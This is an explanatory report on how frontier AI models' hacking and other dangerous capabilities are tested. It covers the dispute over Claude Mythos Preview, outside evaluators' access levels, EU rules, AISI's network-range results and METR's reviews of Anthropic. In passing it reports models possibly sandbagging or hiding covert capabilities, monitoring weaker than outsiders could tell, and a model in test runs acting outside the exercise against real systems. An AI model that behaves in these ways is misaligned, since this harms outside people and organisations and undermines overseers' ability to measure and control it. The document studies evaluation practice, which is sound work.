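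The hint let AISLE's models skip the search for the flaw, and the cost of Anthropic's own search shows how much that helped. Anthropic's most famous find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The attempt that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

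Fort admits that the study doesn't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves, but argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search for them. Anthropic's scaffold did some of this too, by having Claude rank the files and then giving each attempt one file to focus on. AISLE has a commercial reason to say that the system around the model matters more than the model, because its business depends on such a system. Fort later reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished its scan. This is better evidence than the study because AISLE searched a real codebase with no one pointing to the answer, though it doesn't show which company would find more for the same money.

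The OpenBSD flaw, one of Mythos Preview's subtlest finds, was harder for the small models. One reconstructed the whole attack, while another declared the code "robust". The Decoder reported that in a separate replication by the security firm Vidoc, Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did.

AISLE's results are less damaging to Anthropic's claims about exploitation. The FreeBSD attack was too large for the space available, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other solutions, but AISLE did not test them.

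### Attacks on undefended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute had no stake in the argument between these companies. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

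AISI gave the model initial access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and an attacker could keep trying if nobody was defending the network. If someone was, the first failure might alert the staff and end the attack. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

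Anthropic had published similar limits. Its system card reports that in outside testing an early version failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Ottenheimer argues that such failures should have led every report about the model. They deserved more attention, but they are weak evidence of what the model can't do. In the network tests, for example, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still improving.

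### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, or finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, or turning a known weakness into an attack. The announcement had praised the two skills together.

To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced this claim partly to benchmarks that had become so easy that they no longer separated the two models, and partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic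 gave its partners.

Anthropic supplied some of the scores behind the index, including a perfect one on a benchmark it had created. But the model also did unusually well on AISI's networks and on two newer benchmarks by outside researchers, so the evidence for the jump doesn't come only from Anthropic, though the size of the jump is much less certain.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. During those months, Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities. If the number found rose in proportion to spending, a budget 3.6 times as large would explain the May figure without any improvement in the model.

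The results from Firefox come closer to comparing the models on the same software. Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one release, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in a later one. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who quotes Mozilla's announcement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". Ottenheimer's complaint that no partner had confirmed anything was out of date within weeks. The increase still can't be credited to the model alone, because the two searches may have differed in effort and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits other AI models with part of the work.

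The result was very different for curl, a widely used data transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. One program is a small sample, but a large improvement in finding vulnerabilities should be visible in a program that earlier tools had already checked heavily.

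Anthropic did run one test that gave each model the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues tried three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, a little over twice as many as either older model. It also took full control of ten programs, while the older models took control of none.

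The test supports the claim about exploitation, but Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery could disappear if it and Opus 4.6 were given the same budget. Mythos Preview's list price was five times as high, so if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, a defender could run Opus five times for the price of one Mythos Preview attempt. Those five attempts might find just as many crashes, depending on how much their findings overlapped. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save human reviewers a lot of time.

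### Counting the flaws

The claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws rested on less evidence than the announcement suggested. By April, professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. A sample of that size would give a decent estimate if it were random, but Anthropic sent reviewers the bugs it considered most severe. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain of the severity of the rest, but the announcement stated without that caveat that the model had found thousands.

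More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details. For some of the flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, each a short code computed from a hidden document. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use the hash to check that it existed in April, but the hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic (2026) has since reported on its disclosure dashboard that Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The firms work for Anthropic, their total includes bugs that someone else had already reported, and the dashboard covers other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. Even so, a claim of thousands of real flaws now looks believable, though it is less clear how many were high-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview.

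The security firm VulnCheck has been more sceptical. In September it counted 2,736 findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. That was about a tenth of the 26,153 findings Anthropic then claimed, and maintainers had fixed only 202. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws, 629 of them patched.

Even by then, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of what Anthropic reported. That is disappointing for a programme meant to repair important software before attackers get similar tools. It is much weaker evidence about the model's ability, because real flaws can remain unfixed when the volunteers who maintain the software are overworked. The ledger also omits repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own products.

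The number of fixes doesn't show how many reports were wrong, either. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, and it warns that these may include false positives. In its September count, VulnCheck found more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. Some of the withdrawn findings may have been duplicates, but the comparison is a good reason not to apply the 94.2% confirmation rate to everything Anthropic reported.

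### Which claims hold up

| Anthropic's claim in April 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting known flaws | Supported, though the size of the leap is uncertain |
| A leap in finding flaws | Unresolved, because spending rose at the same time |
| 181 working Firefox exploits | Accurate, but overstated if taken to mean many different attacks |
| Thousands of high-severity flaws | Overstated on the April evidence; the number is now believable, the severity less certain |
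| Flaws in every major operating system and browser | Unresolved, because the public dashboard covers only open-source software |
| Non-experts can produce sophisticated exploits | Unresolved |

The claim about non-experts matters most for misuse, and Anthropic supported it with anecdotes about its own engineers. They may have had no security training, but they write software for a living and work at the company that built the model, so they don't represent amateur criminals well. Anthropic didn't say how many of their overnight attempts failed. A trial with ordinary users, a fixed budget and a count of failures would test the claim properly.

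The critics' broadest claim, that Mythos Preview was "pure hype", is less well supported than most of Anthropic's claims, since AISI and outside benchmark designers measured a real advance. But Ottenheimer and AISLE were right about several details that the headlines left out.

This evidence doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, because a true warning can also be good advertising and a sincerely worried company can exaggerate. Anthropic itself published the 4.4% result, the failed sandbox escape and the footnote about its safety policy. A company trying to deceive people would have been more likely to leave these out, though Anthropic could have expected few journalists to read that far. Better evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as what its executives said when they decided to restrict the model, and whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity in April to sell it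 widely.

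## Elicitation by third parties

AISI's tests did much to settle the argument about Mythos Preview, partly because AISI had no model of its own to sell. An outside tester doesn't pay for the safeguards a dangerous result would require or profit from the sales an impressive result might bring. If someone other than the developer decides how much effort to put into the testing, the commercial incentives to test too weakly or to exaggerate the results should both be smaller.

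The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. An outsider can confirm some claims just by reading the developer's records, but finding a capability the developer missed usually takes new tests.

### New tests and reviews of old ones

In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR used an API, which let it send requests to the model while the model stayed on Anthropic's computers. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a little extra evidence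 from Anthropic.

Three months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. It read Anthropic's report, outside research and some evidence that Anthropic had not published. It also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, which it had not made for the review. A reviewer who has tested a developer's models before is better able to notice when a reported score looks too low.

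Reviewing a developer's log and running the test again catch different errors. In the earlier example, a team accepts any low score but reruns a high one, and so misses a dangerous capability about 66% of the time. A reviewer with a complete log would see that the team had repeated only its high scores. An outsider who ran the test once, without seeing the log, would miss the capability 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the team and the outsider would both miss it about 20% of the time (0.66 × 0.3). If the outsider used the developer's broken scaffold, the errors wouldn't be independent and the second test would add much less.

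A reviewer can't tell from test logs whether a model has an ability that nobody elicited. If every run used poor tools, the logs contain only failures, and the reviewer can criticise the tools but can't know what better ones would have achieved. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's RE-Bench scores came to light only because METR had run the tests itself.

Reviewing a developer's records is often more useful than running a new test against over-elicitation and overstatement, though a new test is the better remedy for under-elicitation. An outsider who fails to reproduce an alarming result may have made less effort than the developer. Someone who reads the developer's transcripts can see whether an expert steered the model, how many attempts it needed and whether the target had its defences switched on.

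### Three levels of access

An outside tester with poor access can under-elicit a model as badly as any developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
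| AL1, "black-box" | Send it requests, read its reasoning, use a helpful-only version, switch safety filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune it on their own data, change how it chooses words, see how probable it considered each word | How the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
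| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change its internal calculations, fine-tune it toward goals of their own design | Full test reports and transcripts, design of the developer's scaffold | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is enough for the methods that matter most in hacking tests, such as better prompts, a good scaffold and a large token budget. But it shows the tester only the answers the model happens to give. If a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With AL2, the tester could read the probability of that answer directly.

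Fine-tuning, which also becomes available at AL2, matters more when an attacker could do it too, or when the model may be sandbagging. At AL3, the tester can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that such methods had proved useful on open models but that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one. They thought AL2 was already feasible for the leading companies.

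The case for AL3 is weaker when the concern is criminals who can reach the model only through a chat window or an API, since they won't have access to its activations either. Skilled testers with AL1 and enough time can match them. Deeper access is most useful when the developer's security might fail, when the developer plans to publish the weights, or when the model might be hiding something.

Developers can save outside testers a lot of effort by sharing what they know about a model. A company that has spent months building a scaffold for its model knows which tools the model handles badly, and an outsider with a few days may never find out. But developers don't always share much. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is a little reassuring, but it would not help METR improve a weak test.

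Giving testers more access also creates risks. They could leak a company's methods to a competitor, and a stolen helpful-only model would be valuable to criminals. In its *Update on Security*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and raised its spending on security.

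Outside testers can cause harm themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately left Mythos 5 connected to the internet, as it usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped connecting its hacking tests to the internet by default. Anthropic found four other break-ins to real systems, all during tests built by one outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a configuration error had connected those tests to the internet while the model was told it was in a simulation.

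Having to share its records with an outsider may also lead a developer to look through them more carefully, regardless of the outsider's skill. In the same episode, Anthropic found three of the four incidents in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and came across the material containing the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### The EU's rules and the time testers get

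The most detailed official rules on outside testing are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also get relevant information, enough computing power and staff, and time to design, debug and run their tests. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

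Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, whom developers must use in addition to their own teams. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience with model evaluations, good information security and a willingness to keep commercial secrets. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their inputs to the model or its replies. Without that rule, a developer could train its next model on the evaluators' test questions, perhaps by accident, and invalidate the test.

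A developer can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process, or that was on the market before the code came out. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

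The exemption for similar models could reintroduce the bias that outside testing is supposed to correct. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer runs these tests, so if it under-elicits the new model, the low score could exempt the model from the outside test that would have exposed the problem. As safeguards, the code also requires the developer to know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, and to leave a wide margin for measurement error.

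Testers have often had far less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. (Elsewhere the same paper says one week.) That is about a quarter of the period the code recommends, and it falls short of even AL1. A strong test depends on designing new methods, building a scaffold suited to the model and rerunning tests that failed, but Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't do these things.

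A developer has an understandable reason to keep third-party testing short. The model may still be changing a month before release, so testers who start early may end up testing a different version from the one customers get. The developer could postpone the release to give testers more time, but every extra week would delay its income.

Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum terms for outside evaluations through the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025). According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. It recommends that the developer share the system prompt, information about training, its own results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. The forum also recommends fine-tuning access if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. A small evaluator can cite this shared standard when negotiating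 with a company hundreds of times its size. The company can still refuse, and the two sides still have to negotiate how much access is enough.

### The test of OpenAI's Astra models

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, whose results it published in December 2026, is a good example of an outsider doing its own elicitation. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability when it launched the model in November. A sceptic might have suspected the company of exaggerating the model's ability, for the reasons critics gave about Mythos.

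The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network had no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had beaten in April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

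| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding that run makes little difference, since counting it as a failure would still leave 11 successes in 12, which is almost as striking.

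Luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result, since a model that solves the network three times in four would manage 12 in a row only about 3% of the time. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. It isn't clear how much the error helped. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which suggests that the network was still hard to hack, at least if that model had the same extra access, but this doesn't show that the Astra models would have got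 in without it.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. That seems fair, because one version of the threshold concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and Zero Energy was a hardened target with no intended route in. However, Zero Energy was a simulation without defenders, and OpenAI's definition is about the real world. The test makes it much less likely that OpenAI invented or greatly inflated the danger, though it can't show whether OpenAI also enjoyed the publicity.

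AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from November 10 to 13, far less than 20 business days. That was enough time because the model succeeded. If it had failed every run, AISI would have needed much longer to learn whether the cause was the model, the scaffold or the token budget. Short access periods therefore hinder outside testers most when they are checking a developer's claim that a model is safe.

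Building the test also cost far more than running it. Twelve runs at about $168 each come to roughly $2,000, while the network took specialists months to build. An outside tester needs money mainly for people and for building tests, and must keep building them. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

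Anthropic published a *Risk Report* in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument in the *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skills for acting unnoticed, but the company lists as a limitation that those skills might be stronger than it believes.

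In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

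The review, which METR described as relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This is a weakness because a conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities is only as reliable as the effort made to elicit them. If Anthropic's tests were too weak, Jurkovic and colleagues could have repeated the error by relying on its scores. METR could compare the report with its own experience of Anthropic's models, including the June test of Mythos 5, but that test had failed to find an upper limit.

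Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR says that Anthropic's comments did not change the review's conclusions.

METR then got much deeper access, under different terms, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

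The deeper access did change what METR could say. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, but its private central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

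Anthropic's public sentence was true but left readers with the wrong impression of how close the figure was. Only someone who had seen the private report could have corrected that impression. Readers can't see most of the evidence behind METR's correction, so they have to take much of it on trust. Even when both sides behave well, an evaluator that sees more secrets may be able to publish less of its reasoning.

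### Why an outsider might be biased too

In September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees, and promised that Anthropic would do so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff for this role, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside.

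An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. This is true even of AISI, a government body, which has no regulation to enforce and so needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release with the safeguards off. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may get the company's next model later, or with less information, and could never prove why.

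METR's conduct in 2026 doesn't look like that of a captured evaluator. "Far from adequate" is not a judgment a company would want, and the suggestion that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold was probably unwelcome. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both reviews, as one would expect from either an honest evaluator looking at a low risk or a timid one. Gyges's evidence shows that METR has a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict changed any finding.

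An evaluator paid by developers will want their repeat business, and a developer that can choose among several evaluators can prefer the most lenient. The developer can get more lenient testing without asking anyone to lie, by picking a firm whose methods have found little in the past or by agreeing to only a small budget.

Outside evaluators also have an incentive to find dangerous capabilities that a model lacks. Evaluators become known for alarming results, and hardly anyone reports on a model that did nothing unusual. Many people also go into this work because they already think that AI is dangerous. Even if each evaluator is careful, the public may see a biased selection of results. If ten groups independently test a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will report a danger, which is the result people will hear about.

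AISI had something to gain from a dramatic result on a range it had just built. Its Astra report is credible because AISI disclosed the lack of defenders, the disabled safeguards and its own setup error, which makes it easier for readers to correct for any bias.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects outside inspectors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

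About half of them kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just under the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors had falsified them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

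Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the old system led auditors to misreport even though they were able to measure correctly. Likewise, replacing an AI developer's testers with outsiders probably won't help much if the developer picks the outsiders, pays them and can decline to hire them again.

The details of the Gujarat scheme transfer less well to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a pool of auditors with similar skills. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and very few evaluators can build something like Zero Energy. Drawing an evaluator's name from a list of three isn't very random, but it would still take the choice away from the developer, which may be what matters.

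Rechecking an AI evaluation is harder than rechecking a pollution audit. If an engineer returns to a smokestack and finds twice as much dust, the first auditor either made a mistake or lied. But a second tester might get twice the score from a model just because the first had a smaller token budget. A fair recheck would need the same version of the model and a record of what the first tester was supposed to do. It would also have to penalise errors in both directions, because an AI evaluator can gain from a false alarm, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had little reason to invent pollution.

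The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show that central payment would work without random assignment or rechecks. This is a problem for the most common proposal in AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, starting with contributions organized by the Frontier Model Forum. A fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company. But if each developer could still choose its evaluator, or if the companies' own forum decided who got grants, the most lenient evaluators might still get the most work.

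### What governments can ask for

A government can pay its own testers and doesn't need repeat business. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result works like a licensing system in practice. The order's 30 days, or about 21 business days, are a maximum, whereas the EU's 20 business days are a minimum.

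The order provides for access to a model but doesn't require anyone to elicit its abilities again. Government testers could use that access to test the model hard for a month or to look quickly at the developer's results. CAISI has the skills to run its own tests, as it did with DeepSeek V4. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell which models the government has tested under it or how thoroughly.

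The EU may have more access than AL1 offers when it tests models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes draft rules that would let the Commission examine a model's weights and the computers it runs on, with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission could then carry out fresh elicitation, including fine-tuning the model without asking the developer to do it. It would still have to decide to use these powers and find people with the skills to do so.

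Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. AVERI argues that a credible audit depends on deep, secure access to non-public information.

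An audit doesn't necessarily require new elicitation. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework by reading documents and interviewing staff, and can give a good rating to a developer that carefully ran a weak test. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release. It could still catch a developer that promised 50 attempts and made five, or that reran only the tests that gave alarming results, because both would be in the records.

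New methods could make repeat tests easier to include. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a 2026 pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. The company's researchers expect this protection to matter most in hacking tests and in tests by governments. An auditor with such a tool could keep the prompts secret while rerunning a sample of a developer's dangerous-capability tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat revisited a sample of the factories.

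## Reporting how much effort went into a test

Most people who read a test result can't rerun the test, so they have to judge the score from the developer's account, usually a model report (also called a model card or system card) published with the model. If the report describes the effort put into the test as well as the score, readers can estimate whether a stronger test would have changed the result. For instance, OpenAI's easy version of the virology test hid o3's progress, but outsiders could work out why because OpenAI had disclosed the test's format.

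### What a reader needs to know

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and non-profits. The standard has 28 items. A report earns half a point for giving the minimum information on an item and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest.

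Three of the standard's reporting items concern elicitation. One covers which version of the model the developer tested and how its abilities compare with those of the version on sale. Another covers which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get past them, and how often the model refused. The longest covers the prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling method and any fine-tuning. Other parts of the standard cover repeated runs and how the developer reached its conclusion.

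| What to report | Why it matters | Place in STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Customers may get a stronger model than the one tested | Minimum |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal scores the same as an inability | Minimum |
| Tools and scaffold | A model without a command line can't show what it would do with one | Minimum |
| Attempts | An average and a best result can differ several-fold | Sampling method is minimum; number of runs is for full credit |
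| Token or time limit | It shows where the test stopped | Full credit |
| Fine-tuning | It can bring out abilities that prompts don't | Minimum; the training data is for full credit |
| Staff time | Prompts and scaffolds take skilled work | Only for attempts to get past safeguards |
| Faults found and fixed | A broken tool lowers the score | Not required |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | It shows whether the test could have mattered | Minimum |

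The two weakest entries, staff time and faults, are important for detecting commercial bias. McCaslin and colleagues include both in an invented example of good reporting, in which six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation and read transcripts for spurious failures. But a report can get full marks without including such details. A list of repairs would help reveal motivated stopping, because a reader could see whether the team looked for faults as carefully after a low score as after a high one.

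McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the model scored better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. A developer that tests only the version trained not to refuse, called the helpful-only model, may therefore get too low a score, so testing both versions is safer.

In the last row of the table, the developer must say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. Google did not change its conclusion about AI research when its score rose almost fivefold. If it had named a score that would have changed its mind, readers would know whether the test had any bearing on the decision.

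STREAM grades only the reporting, so a frank report of a very bad test could get full marks. Outsiders still have to criticise the test themselves, but a high grade means they have enough information to do so.

### Reading an effort curve

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 100 hacking tasks with three token budgets. These figures are invented.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
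|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 35% | 31% |
| 100 million | 50% | 32% |

If the developer published only the top row, the models would look equally capable. The full table shows that Model A gained 15 points each time the budget grew tenfold. Its score was still rising at 100 million tokens, so 50% is not an upper bound on its capability. If the trend continued, it would reach 65% at a billion tokens. Model B gained 11 points from the first increase and only one from the second, which suggests that its score has nearly levelled off.

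Model B's score of 32% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points either way, although using the same tasks at each budget makes comparisons between budgets more precise than that. The curve also describes only one setup. If a faulty tool made 68 of the tasks impossible, the score could never exceed 32%, however many tokens the model had. Better tools could raise the whole curve, as they raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow test.

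Readers can also use the table to detect over-elicitation. Suppose the reference actor is a criminal who can afford 10 million tokens per task, and the developer treats a score of 40% as dangerous. Model A passes that threshold with 50% at 100 million tokens, but scores only 35% on the criminal's budget. If the developer announced that this criminal could succeed half the time, a reader could correct the claim with the table, but not with the 50% score alone.

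The 50% figure may be too low for an attacker who can afford a billion tokens. It is too high for the poorer criminal, who can afford only 10 million, but that may soon change. If the price of computation falls by 90%, the same money will buy 100 million tokens, and the criminal will reach 50% with the same model. A curve lets readers adjust for these differences themselves.

STREAM similarly asks for results under different test conditions. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a model scores 47.3% in the standard test, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger resource limit and the testers count the best of five attempts. The last step changes two things, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the larger limit. An effort curve is easier to interpret if the testers vary one thing at a time.

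### What developers publish

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the evaluations met the item on full elicitation detail, and none of the companies specified what would have falsified their report's conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally.

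The reports did better on other items. For 16 of the 23 items that Reed and colleagues compared, at least one evaluation met the item at least partially. But quality varied even within a single report, with OpenAI meeting at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best total for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

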